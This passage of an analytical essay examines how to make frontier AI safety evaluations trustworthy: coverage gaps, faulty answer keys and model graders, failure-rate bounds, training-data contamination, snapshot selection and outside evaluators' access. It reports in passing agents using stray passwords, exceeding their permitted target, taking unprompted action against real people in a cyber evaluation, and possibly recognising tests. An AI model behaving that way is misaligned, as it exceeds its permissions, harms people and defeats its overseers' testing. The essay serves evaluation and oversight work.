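Testers can't rely on a worst-case language either, because Grok and Llama showed opposite results. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that versions of a prompt in 12 South Asian languages led to the same safety judgement only 12.8% of the time. Not all of the disagreements were dangerous, since some came from models refusing harmless requests.

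Road conditions change slowly, but a single product update can make a frontier model's list out of date. A chatbot that gains memory can carry a malicious instruction from one conversation into the next, and one that works with other agents can receive such an instruction from them. Li, Fung and colleagues count two agent-safety benchmarks in 2023 and 40 by early 2026. A suite complete for a chatbot in 2023 would have no cells for most of what the newer benchmarks test. Developers should review the list whenever they add a tool, a kind of memory or a new way for agents to communicate, just as they should repeat tests after changing the system.

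### Is a list of gaps enough?

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues accept gaps that a team has found and justified. A frontier developer could likewise leave cells of the grid empty if it identified and justified each gap, so the size of the grid is not a decisive objection.

For combinations of listed values, this is easy to check. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a data set. If the chat assistant's suite covers 900 of the 1,023 pairs, its pairwise coverage is 88%, and the other 123 pairs belong on the list of gaps. An auditor could recount them with a short program, then read the developer's reasons. Part of the list might look like this:

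| Gap | Why it exists | Why the developer accepts it | When to review it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions in six languages | No graders speak them | They are 0.3% of medical questions | Their share reaches 1% |
| Weapons requests in the same six languages | No graders speak them | It doesn't, because an attacker can choose the language | Before release |
| Role-plays of over 100 messages | They take hours to write and grade | Results were the same at 10 and 50 messages | Any failure in a long conversation |
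| Conversations that the assistant has summarised | The feature is new | It has no argument yet, so it keeps the feature switched off | Before switching it on |

The first two gaps both come from low traffic, but they need different responses. Low traffic is a good reason to tolerate a gap when the danger is an honest mistake, but not when it is misuse. The auditor can challenge the third reason, because a model might behave consistently for 50 messages and change later.

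A list like this meets all three conditions for carrying over, because developers can state it, auditors can check it, and an unexplained gap weakens the safety claim. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed (34%) included a statement of what they left out. They give the example of a benchmark of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. If its documentation lists manipulation over several messages as excluded, a company knows it needs another test for that. But a full list could show attackers what to try, so the developer might give it to the auditor and publish only a summary.

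The list can't include a dimension that nobody has thought of, and AMLAS doesn't fully solve this problem for cars either. But a developer can record how it searched for missing dimensions. One method is to try to place every failure found by red-teamers, users or incident investigators on the grid. If six of the last 50 failures depended on a condition the list didn't cover, the developer should extend the list and expect to find more missing dimensions.

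Another method is to have two teams search separately. If one finds 30 kinds of failure, the other finds 24, and 18 are the same, they have found 36 in total. If the searches were independent and every kind was equally easy to find, there would be about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 kinds, so about four would remain to be found. But the teams will probably have read the same papers and noticed the same obvious problems, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The developer should treat four as a minimum and choose a second team with a different background, such as fraud investigators or native speakers of the less-tested languages.

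## Are the answers graded correctly, and are there enough of them?

A suite can have a test item for every important condition and still give a wrong score, because whoever judges the answers can make mistakes. If two people disagree about whether a photograph shows a stop sign, they can go back to the road and check. Under EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper, applicants write their own labelling rules and take special care over ground-truth labels.

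Developers can check some frontier test items just as firmly, for example by reading a log to see whether an agent used the password. But judging whether a chatbot's pension advice was unsafe depends on a written standard and on who applies it. Experts are expensive, so developers often use another model as the grader.

### Errors in answer keys

Even questions with exact answers can have faulty answer keys. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems, some of which would take a researcher days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch adjusted several models' scores because one Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader and another had an error in its problem statement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors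 in about a third of all the benchmark's problems.

Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Stewart described the errors as "small but critical" and reported that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. The similar ranking is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which model is best, but a capability threshold depends on the score itself. With 19 of 50 problems faulty, a model that could solve everything might have scored as little as 62% on the old Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new one.

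Other audits have found the same pattern. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, raised the scores of eight models by 7–10 percentage points on average, and by 30–40 points on the items that had been wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of 612 medical questions, mostly ones on which the leading models had disagreed or all twelve models tested had failed. It found fault with 125, and removing them raised every model's score by two or three points. Among the questions that no model solved, there were 94 on which at least eight models had given the same "wrong" answer, and the audit faulted 59 of those. Such agreement is a useful warning sign, but the auditor was also a model and may share the others' mistakes, so clinicians still need to check its findings.

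Sometimes the answer key is correct but the grading program makes mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as run in the HELM evaluation framework. About 30 were invalid. Roughly one had a wrong answer key, one was ambiguous, and the rest had grading faults.

Careful human review does not catch every error. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit that found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a human-reviewed test of scientific programming. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12, some of which had made tasks impossible. An audit of 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that undetected errors can spread because developers copy old labels into new benchmarks.

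A developer who claims that a model can't do something could therefore be required to run a known solution to each task through the same grader, to show that every task is solvable. An auditor can repeat that check in minutes. It would have caught the 30 broken hacking tasks in the earlier example.

No such check exists for matters of judgement. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test split of HH-RLHF, a data set in which people chose the better of two answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 labelling errors. At least two of three models agreed on 118 of these, and all three agreed on only 38, so the error count differed fivefold between the loosest and strictest standards.

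### When a model does the grading

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compares a GPT-5 grader with human labels. People had judged 1,250 answers from two models for each of four kinds of harmful content, making 5,000 decisions. The grader agreed with 93.4% of these decisions, but a grader that called everything safe would have agreed with 97%. The GPT-5 grader found only 70 of the 146 harmful cases and raised 233 false alarms. Its errors mostly involved educational or explanatory answers, or answers containing alarming words.

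In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, a grader missed very few of the unsafe answers among 500 that humans checked. But it wrongly flagged as unsafe many refusals that went on to explain why a request was dangerous.

| Grader | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 in Hu and colleagues | 76 of 146 (52%) | 233 of 4,854 (4.8%) |
| Grader in *SARSteer* | 3 of 186 (1.6%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |

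An auditor can't assume which way a grader will err. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of four models missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged good answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that model graders were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better on overt harms such as violence.

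Graders seem to do better when they have something to compare an answer with. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the grader had a summary of the expected unsafe answer to each question. It agreed with two human annotators on 95–96% of 100 examples, and the humans agreed with each other on 97%.

Even a much better grader than GPT-5 in the table can distort a score when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, and the grader misses 20% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 99 of the 9,900 safe ones:

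observed rate = (1% × 80%) + (99% × 1%) = 0.8% + 0.99% = 1.79%

The observed rate is nearly double the true one, and 55% of the flagged answers are safe, even though the grader judges almost 99% of all answers correctly. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the observed rate falls only to about 1.4%, so most of the relative improvement doesn't show up. At high failure rates, the observed rate is too low instead. If 10% of the answers were unsafe, it would be 8.9%.

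Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can undo the distortion:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (1.79% − 1%) / 0.79 = 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from answers that people have also graded, and carrying the uncertainty in those estimates through to the final figure. For rare failures, this takes a lot of human grading. If people check 200 safe answers and find that the grader flagged two, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anything from 0.1% to 3.6%. At the upper end, the formula gives a negative rate of unsafe answers. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to check about 9,500 safe answers.

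It takes less work for people to read all 179 flagged answers and discard the false alarms. The developer can then estimate how often the grader misses unsafe answers by giving it a few hundred already known to be unsafe. These need to resemble the unsafe answers the tested model would write, or the estimate will be too optimistic.

Skipping this step is risky when a grader reports almost no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, concludes that if a grader misses many failures, a near-zero reported failure rate is almost no evidence about the true rate. If a grader finds only one failure in five and never raises a false alarm, a reported failure rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%.

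A workable accuracy requirement would be: "For each category, the developer reports how often the grader misses failures and how often it flags acceptable answers, measured against human grades on answers from the tested model." An auditor could regrade a sample. Measuring each category separately matters because grading errors vary between categories. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, transforming the questions increased graders' disagreement with the reference labels in 45 of 49 combinations of grader and category.

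### What a clean result can show

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes and the model passes every item. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the model fails with probability p on each item, and the items are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

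(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A model that passes all 1,000 test items could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. If users make ten million relevant requests a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure.

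The programming agent from the password example has a more manageable limit of one failure in 480, which takes 1,440 items without a failure to demonstrate. But an agent that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of passing, so the test would reject many acceptable agents. Allowing one failure makes such rejections less likely but raises the number of items to about 2,280. The developer has to choose between the two designs before seeing any results, since otherwise it could keep adding items until the agent passes.

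Grading errors further weaken the bound on the failure rate. If the grader misses 20% of failures, 1,000 items with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 0.375% rather than 0.3%. If it misses 80%, the bound is 1.5%.

For an inability claim, p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attackers can try again. A model that fails 1,000 independent attempts might still succeed 0.3% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

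### A thousand items that count as 95

Developers often write a template and fill in the details. "Write an email from [bank] asking the customer to confirm [detail]" can become 20 test items in a minute. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others, so the 20 items contain much less information than 20 unrelated ones. If each template produces m items whose results have a correlation of ρ, then:

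effective sample size = number of items / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 50 templates of 20 items with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95. The upper bound after a clean run is therefore roughly 3% instead of 0.3%. Adding more items per template hardly helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 50 / 0.5 = 100. Writing more templates helps more, since 200 templates of five items each, with the same correlation, give an effective sample of about 333.

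Repeated attempts at the same task have the same problem. In the hospital example, a model failed ten times on each of 40 practice networks. Those 400 attempts would count as about 73 independent attempts if the correlation between attempts on the same network were 0.5.

When a model passes every item, developers can't estimate the correlation from that run, because every result is the same. They can estimate it from an earlier model that failed some of the items, and should otherwise assume a high value. They can at least report the number of templates next to the number of items, which an auditor can verify by reading the suite.

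### Where to spend the items

About 300 items with no failures are enough to bound a failure rate at 1%. Testing that many for each of the 115,200 combinations of hazard, language and other conditions in the chat assistant's grid would take about 34.6 million items. Grading them by hand at five minutes each would take about 1,500 person-years of full-time work. If a model graded them instead and wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, people would still have about 346,000 false alarms to read.

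A developer could instead spread a thousandth as many items, 34,560, evenly over the grid. Each of the 12 hazards would get 2,880 items, enough for a bound of about 0.1%. Each of the 20 languages would get 1,728, for a bound of 0.17%, and each pair of hazard and language would get 144, for a bound of 2%. These bounds apply to averages over all the other conditions, so a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of hazard, language and way of asking could easily go unnoticed.

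In the data from Hu and colleagues, the average obscures a weakness on sexual content. The models gave harmful answers to 24.9% of harmful prompts in that category, compared with 7–11% in the other three, and the pooled rate was 11.9%. If the suite had contained only 20 sexual prompts instead of 189, the pooled rate would have been about 9%, and the weakness would have been almost invisible. A model grader could have obscured it further, because the GPT-5 grader missed more harmful answers in the sexual category than in any other and raised the most false alarms about violence.

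Reporting each category separately solves this problem, provided each has enough items. The number needed depends on the rate of dangerous answers the developer will tolerate in that category. If the limit is one in 100 requests about minor fraud but one in 10,000 about weapons, the developer needs 300 fraud items and 30,000 weapons items, all without a dangerous answer. An equal split would waste items on fraud or leave too few to support the weapons claim. Equal numbers make sense when the categories have the same limit, or when the developer wants to compare them.

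A test suite meant to show that a model lacks a capability should be deliberately unbalanced. Once a model can do the easy hacking tasks, more of them add no evidence of inability, so the developer should concentrate on tasks at the difficulty where the model begins to fail. For frontier models, the balance requirement should therefore be that each category has enough items to support the claim made about it.

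### Do generalisation bounds help?

Under LM-04, EASA asks for a bound on the generalisation gap between development and use, not a minimum number of samples. Bounds based on the VC dimension, a measure of a model's flexibility, were already useless for a fairly modest image detector.

These bounds are no better for a frontier model. If its VC dimension is one trillion and its developers train it on 15 trillion words, EASA's example formula gives a gap of up to 48 percentage points. This calculation is generous, because a VC dimension of one trillion is probably too low for a model with a trillion parameters, and it treats every word as an independent sample. Even a tight bound would limit only how often the model mispredicts the next word in text like its training data, not how often it gives dangerous advice.

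Other bounds measure a network's complexity by the size of its parameters. The final report of MLEAP, the research project that EASA commissioned, warns that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on one of them may do worse on new data.

EASA also accepts test-based bounds, including the rule of three. When a test finds no failures, this rule gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the earlier figure of 38,000 images. After 1,000 items with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% under the rule of three and 3.9% under Hoeffding's inequality. A frontier developer could therefore meet the purpose of LM-04 by reporting an upper bound based on its test results, without any theory of how the model learned.

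All these figures are valid only if testers sample the items as they would occur in real use. That condition fails if traffic changes or the model detects the test, and items that experts derive from a threat model don't meet it. A clean run on such items puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kinds of attack the experts wrote, so the developer has to argue separately that real attackers would do no better.

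## Can test data be kept independent of the model and its developers?

The rule of three holds only if nobody used the test items to build or choose the model. Safety engineers protect that assumption by keeping verification data independent of development. For a frontier model, independence has three separate requirements: the test items must be absent from the development data, the developers must know nothing about them that could influence the model, and people other than the developers must carry out the verification.

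A road-sign team can come close to meeting all three by photographing new roads, keeping the images on a locked server and paying another team to run the test. Frontier developers train on much of the public web, so test items can end up in the training data without anyone deciding to include them. They also run the same test suites for months while a model is still changing, and usually decide which outsiders may test it.

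Contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data, matters more for some claims than others. It can make a model look better at programming, or better behaved, than it is, but it rarely undermines a claim that the model can't do something. If a model was trained on the solution to a hacking task and still fails, the evidence of inability is, if anything, stronger.

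### How test items get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways training data becomes contaminated. Web crawlers collect a benchmark's files. Blog posts and teaching materials repeat its problems with the solutions. Developers fine-tune models on question-and-answer sets that resemble the benchmark. Some developers deliberately include test items in the training data to rank higher on a leaderboard.

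Synthetic data can also bring test items into training. Suppose a developer removes every copy of a benchmark from its web data, then asks an older model to write 100,000 practice problems for training a new one. If the older model learned from the benchmark, some of its problems will be test items with the names and numbers changed. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), fragments of solutions and records of discussions can also point a model towards the right answer after the original questions have been removed.

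A developer can also train a model for a particular test without copying any of it. To raise its agent's score on a customer-service test suite, a company might build 5,000 training tasks with the same tools and grading rule and similar customers. This is ordinary training if real customers behave like the ones in the suite, but the score is then weaker evidence of how the agent would handle situations unlike those in its training.

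### Searching for copies

Developers usually look for contamination with an overlap search. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models, turned the items of 208 benchmarks into an index of text sequences, each eight units long, and searched every training document for a match. In the worst-affected data, 0.026% of documents matched. Even this small share would amount to 2,600 documents in a collection of ten million, which is more than the number of items in many benchmarks.

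The team removed matching documents only for the 18 benchmarks it reports results on. An outside tester who chose one of the other 190 could therefore be using items the developers had found in the training data and left there. The team also acknowledges that its search misses paraphrased or translated items.

Such items appear to be common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for "semantic duplicates", training examples that share a test item's logic but are worded differently, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched all the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, and 1% of its earlier web data. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set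 from programming contests. They then tried the filters that developers have described for recent models. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and only 0.6% of those for MBPP.

The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of programs will contain several of those. Learning to write one from such examples isn't cheating. An experiment with MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, is more worrying. The researchers trained models on reworded versions of half its items. Even when these made up only four in every 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers had estimated for real training data, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In a related experiment with more duplicates, scores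 on a similar benchmark stayed flat, which suggests that the model had become better at MuSR rather than at reasoning. However, Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on that benchmark, so an improvement could have been hard to see.

Overlap search also has a practical drawback, because whoever runs it needs both the test items and the training data. If the developer runs the search, it sees the hidden test suite. The evaluator could instead hand over only hashes, which are codes computed from sequences in the test items. The developer could match these against its data but could not easily recover the questions from them. An auditor would still have to watch the search or trust the reported number of matches.

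A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that developers can filter out any document containing it from their training data. If a model can reproduce the code, it has almost certainly trained on one of those files. The method fails when somebody copies a question into a blog post without the code, or when developers don't apply the filter.

### Writing a second test

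Researchers without access to a model's training data can check whether it has seen a test's answers by writing a new test that closely matches the old one. If the model does much better on the old test, it has probably seen some of the answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model, and the 1,205 that remained after checks for errors and similar difficulty became the new test, GSM1k. People given four old problems and one new one identified the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

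Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought the best explanation was that strong models could solve new school problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. A small gap therefore does not prove that the training data was clean.

Twin tests have two further weaknesses. With 1,200 items in each test and an accuracy of 90%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 2.4 percentage points, so testers would miss a smaller effect. In the MuSR experiment with more duplicates, scores rose by about 20 points both on items the model had practised and on items it hadn't, so a twin written in the same style as the original would probably have shown no gap. To catch this kind of contamination, testers would need a test of the same ability in a different form.

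### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it because of two problems, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an older model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

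The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original bug fix or exact details of the text for some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes, so OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts hadn't revealed too much.

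This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in programming, because OpenAI reports neither the number of contaminated tasks nor a score without them. The closest figure it gives is the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the suite, so contamination could have had an effect about as large as the six-point rise in the best score over the previous six months.

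One of the 31 also shows how hard such leaks are to prevent. The hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 reproduced it from the software's release notes, which were in its training data. Programmers normally read release notes, and no model developer would think to remove them from training data as test material.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Models had nevertheless scored up to 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks, perhaps because some tests accept incomplete solutions. A test suite with fairly little contamination can therefore still provide poor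 evidence.

### One suite, a hundred snapshots

Test data loses its independence when developers use the scores to choose a model, even if the model never trains on the test items. AMLAS allows developers to compare candidate models on internal test data but reserves the verification data for the end. A frontier developer that runs an evaluation suite on every snapshot and changes the training when the score drops is using the suite as internal test data.

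The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a suite has 1,000 independent items and a snapshot would answer 95% of all such items correctly. Its score will vary by chance:

standard error = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points

Now suppose the developer has 100 snapshots, all exactly this good, and picks the one with the highest score. A standard upper limit on the average gain from picking the best of N is:

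gain ≤ standard error × √(2 × ln N) = 0.69 × √(2 × ln 100) ≈ 2.1 points

If the scores vary independently and follow a bell curve, the average gain is somewhat smaller, about 1.7 points. The chosen snapshot then appears to have an error rate of 3.3% instead of 5%, about a third lower. On 1,000 new items, it would make as many errors as the others. Snapshots of one model tend to fail the same items, so their scores move together and choosing the highest gains less from chance. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the gain would fall to about 1.2 points.

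Selecting a model by its test results makes those results less reliable, more so when the claim depends on a test with no failures. The programming agent from the password example had to pass 1,440 items without a failure to show that it uses a stray password at most once in 480 opportunities. An agent exactly at that limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer independently tests 20 such snapshots in order to release one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

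For a dangerous ability, the same luck can favour safety, because a developer that strengthens its safeguards as soon as any snapshot crosses a threshold will tend to act a little too early.

A workable requirement would be for the developer to log every run of the suite, including the model snapshot, the date and who saw the results, and to base its safety claim on items that it first ran after choosing the model. An auditor could compare the log with the developer's computing records. If a developer tested 20 snapshots and logged only one, its claim is much weaker than it looks.

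### Private tests and when to retire them

Evaluators usually hide information by keeping the test private, but testing a proprietary model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to several companies this way. They believed that companies don't usually train on such data, but as a precaution they sent a few finished problems to no one.

They also decided in advance to publish the test once three open models of different origins scored 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. A fixed publication date is useful for safety suites too. Outsiders have to take a suite's quality on trust while it is in use, but once it is published they can check whether the old results meant what the developer claimed.

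That trust can be misplaced. The public can see only 12 of the 338 problems in the current FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. When Epoch AI first released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors (Epoch AI, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). The AI-assisted review in May 2026 found fatal errors in about a third. More readers might have found them sooner, but publication doesn't guarantee this, since SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI announced its findings. A private suite could get much of the benefit of publication from a few outside reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements and have no part in developing the model.

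Mathematics benchmarks can avoid this difficulty by using unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. There were no answers to leak, and a computer can check any proof a model produces. But each problem loses this advantage when somebody publishes a solution. Safety suites have no real equivalent, because the right answers to questions such as "should the agent use this password?" are already known.

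### Who owned FrontierMath?

A company can still have access to a private test that evaluates its models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, then announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

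After a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the benchmark's funding, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

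The held-out problems offer a partial check on whether access helped. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report separate scores for problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and for the rest:

| OpenAI model | Part of FrontierMath | Solved, solutions visible to OpenAI | Solved, solutions held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
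| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI couldn't see, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce, though the held-out problems may have been easier. On the larger set, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. With only 53 held-out problems, the gap would have to be around 15 points to rule out chance, so the comparison can't exclude a moderate advantage. A holdout set needs to be large, and its problems should be chosen at random.

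These scores provide no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The arrangement was still poor for a safety test, because the company being tested decided who else could inspect the evidence. A better contract would give the evaluator ownership of the problems, let it name its funder from the start, and put any promise about training in writing.

### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

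Independence also requires evaluators outside the company who can test the model properly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. They mostly worked through external interfaces, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. An evaluator with such limited access can run its own hidden test items but can't see the training data, find out how many snapshots the company tried or check whether the company monitors its models at work.

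Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that final testing also comes too late, because a model could cause harm inside the company months before release. The Hugging Face breach, which led OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules, arose during development, long before a final test would have taken place.

In September 2026 the leaders of frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given such access to METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups in November. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators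 lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. GovAI's paper recommends continuous assessments, a detailed public report at least every quarter and an agreed procedure for raising serious concerns.

Closer access makes the evaluators better informed but less independent in one respect, because the company can end the arrangement. It also lets them test more snapshots. If they show developers the results each time, their hidden items will become internal test data too, so they need to keep some items in reserve for the final decision.

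Government institutes are funded differently, but they also need developers' permission to test models. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK's AI Security Institute would reportedly not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

During one of the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October. During that pause, OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A safety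 case that relies on outside testers therefore needs to cover what happens when they are unavailable.

In aviation, companies that apply for EASA's approval produce most of the evidence about their own components. When EASA asks for an objective "with independence", a colleague who didn't do the original work may be enough to meet that requirement. But EASA can withhold approval, and a manufacturer can't avoid its questions by declining to submit the aircraft. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, explains in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

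This difference probably matters more than who pays for the tests. An evaluator with its own money but no access learns little, and one with access but no influence over the release can find a serious failure and still be unable to stop the company from releasing the model. Under AMLAS, verifiers should be more independent the more critical the model is, so for catastrophic risks they should at least belong to a separate organisation. A frontier developer could adopt this practice voluntarily and publish any refusal of access, along with the reason.

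### Training against the failures that testers find

Keeping test data strictly secret seems to conflict with safety. If evaluators discover that an agent uses stolen passwords, they can't reasonably keep quiet to protect their test items, and the developer has to train against the behaviour.

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues propose fixing the whole class of failure and verifying the model on members of the class that developers haven't seen. The evaluators could therefore describe the class to the developers as "the agent uses access that nobody gave it", give them a few examples and keep the rest for testing.

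There is some encouraging evidence for language models, but it is limited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation, based on the Hugging Face breach, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This would show that Astra had learned to respect limits in general only if the scenarios differed from anything in its training. Otherwise, Astra may have learned to behave well only in scenarios that resemble the breach, or to recognise them as tests.

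In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on half of a benchmark helped with the unseen half but mostly not with related benchmarks. A safety team that collected 1,000 failures, trained on 500 and tested on the other 500 might see a similar improvement and wrongly conclude that it extended to real use. The experiments concerned reasoning and programming with fairly small models, so safety training in a frontier model could generalise better or worse.

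A more demanding design divides the class into families of situations. For unauthorised access, the families might include passwords left in files, a colleague's open session and a server that someone forgot to lock. Suppose there are 12 families. The developer trains on eight, and a separate team writes test items for the other four. If failures drop from 20% to 1% in the families used for training but only to 9% in the hidden ones, the fix has only partly generalised, and 9% is the better estimate of the failure rate in situations nobody has thought of.

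A perfect result on four hidden families would be limited evidence, however many items each family contained. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if the model fails in a proportion p of all possible families, the chance of finding no failure in four random ones is (1 − p)<sup>4</sup>. This chance is 5% when p is 0.53, so the model could still fail in half of all families. To lower this upper bound to 5% of families, the team would need 59 hidden families without a failure. Each family that does reveal a failure goes to the developers for the next round of training, and the testers have to invent a replacement.

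## What does an audit of two real evaluation suites find?

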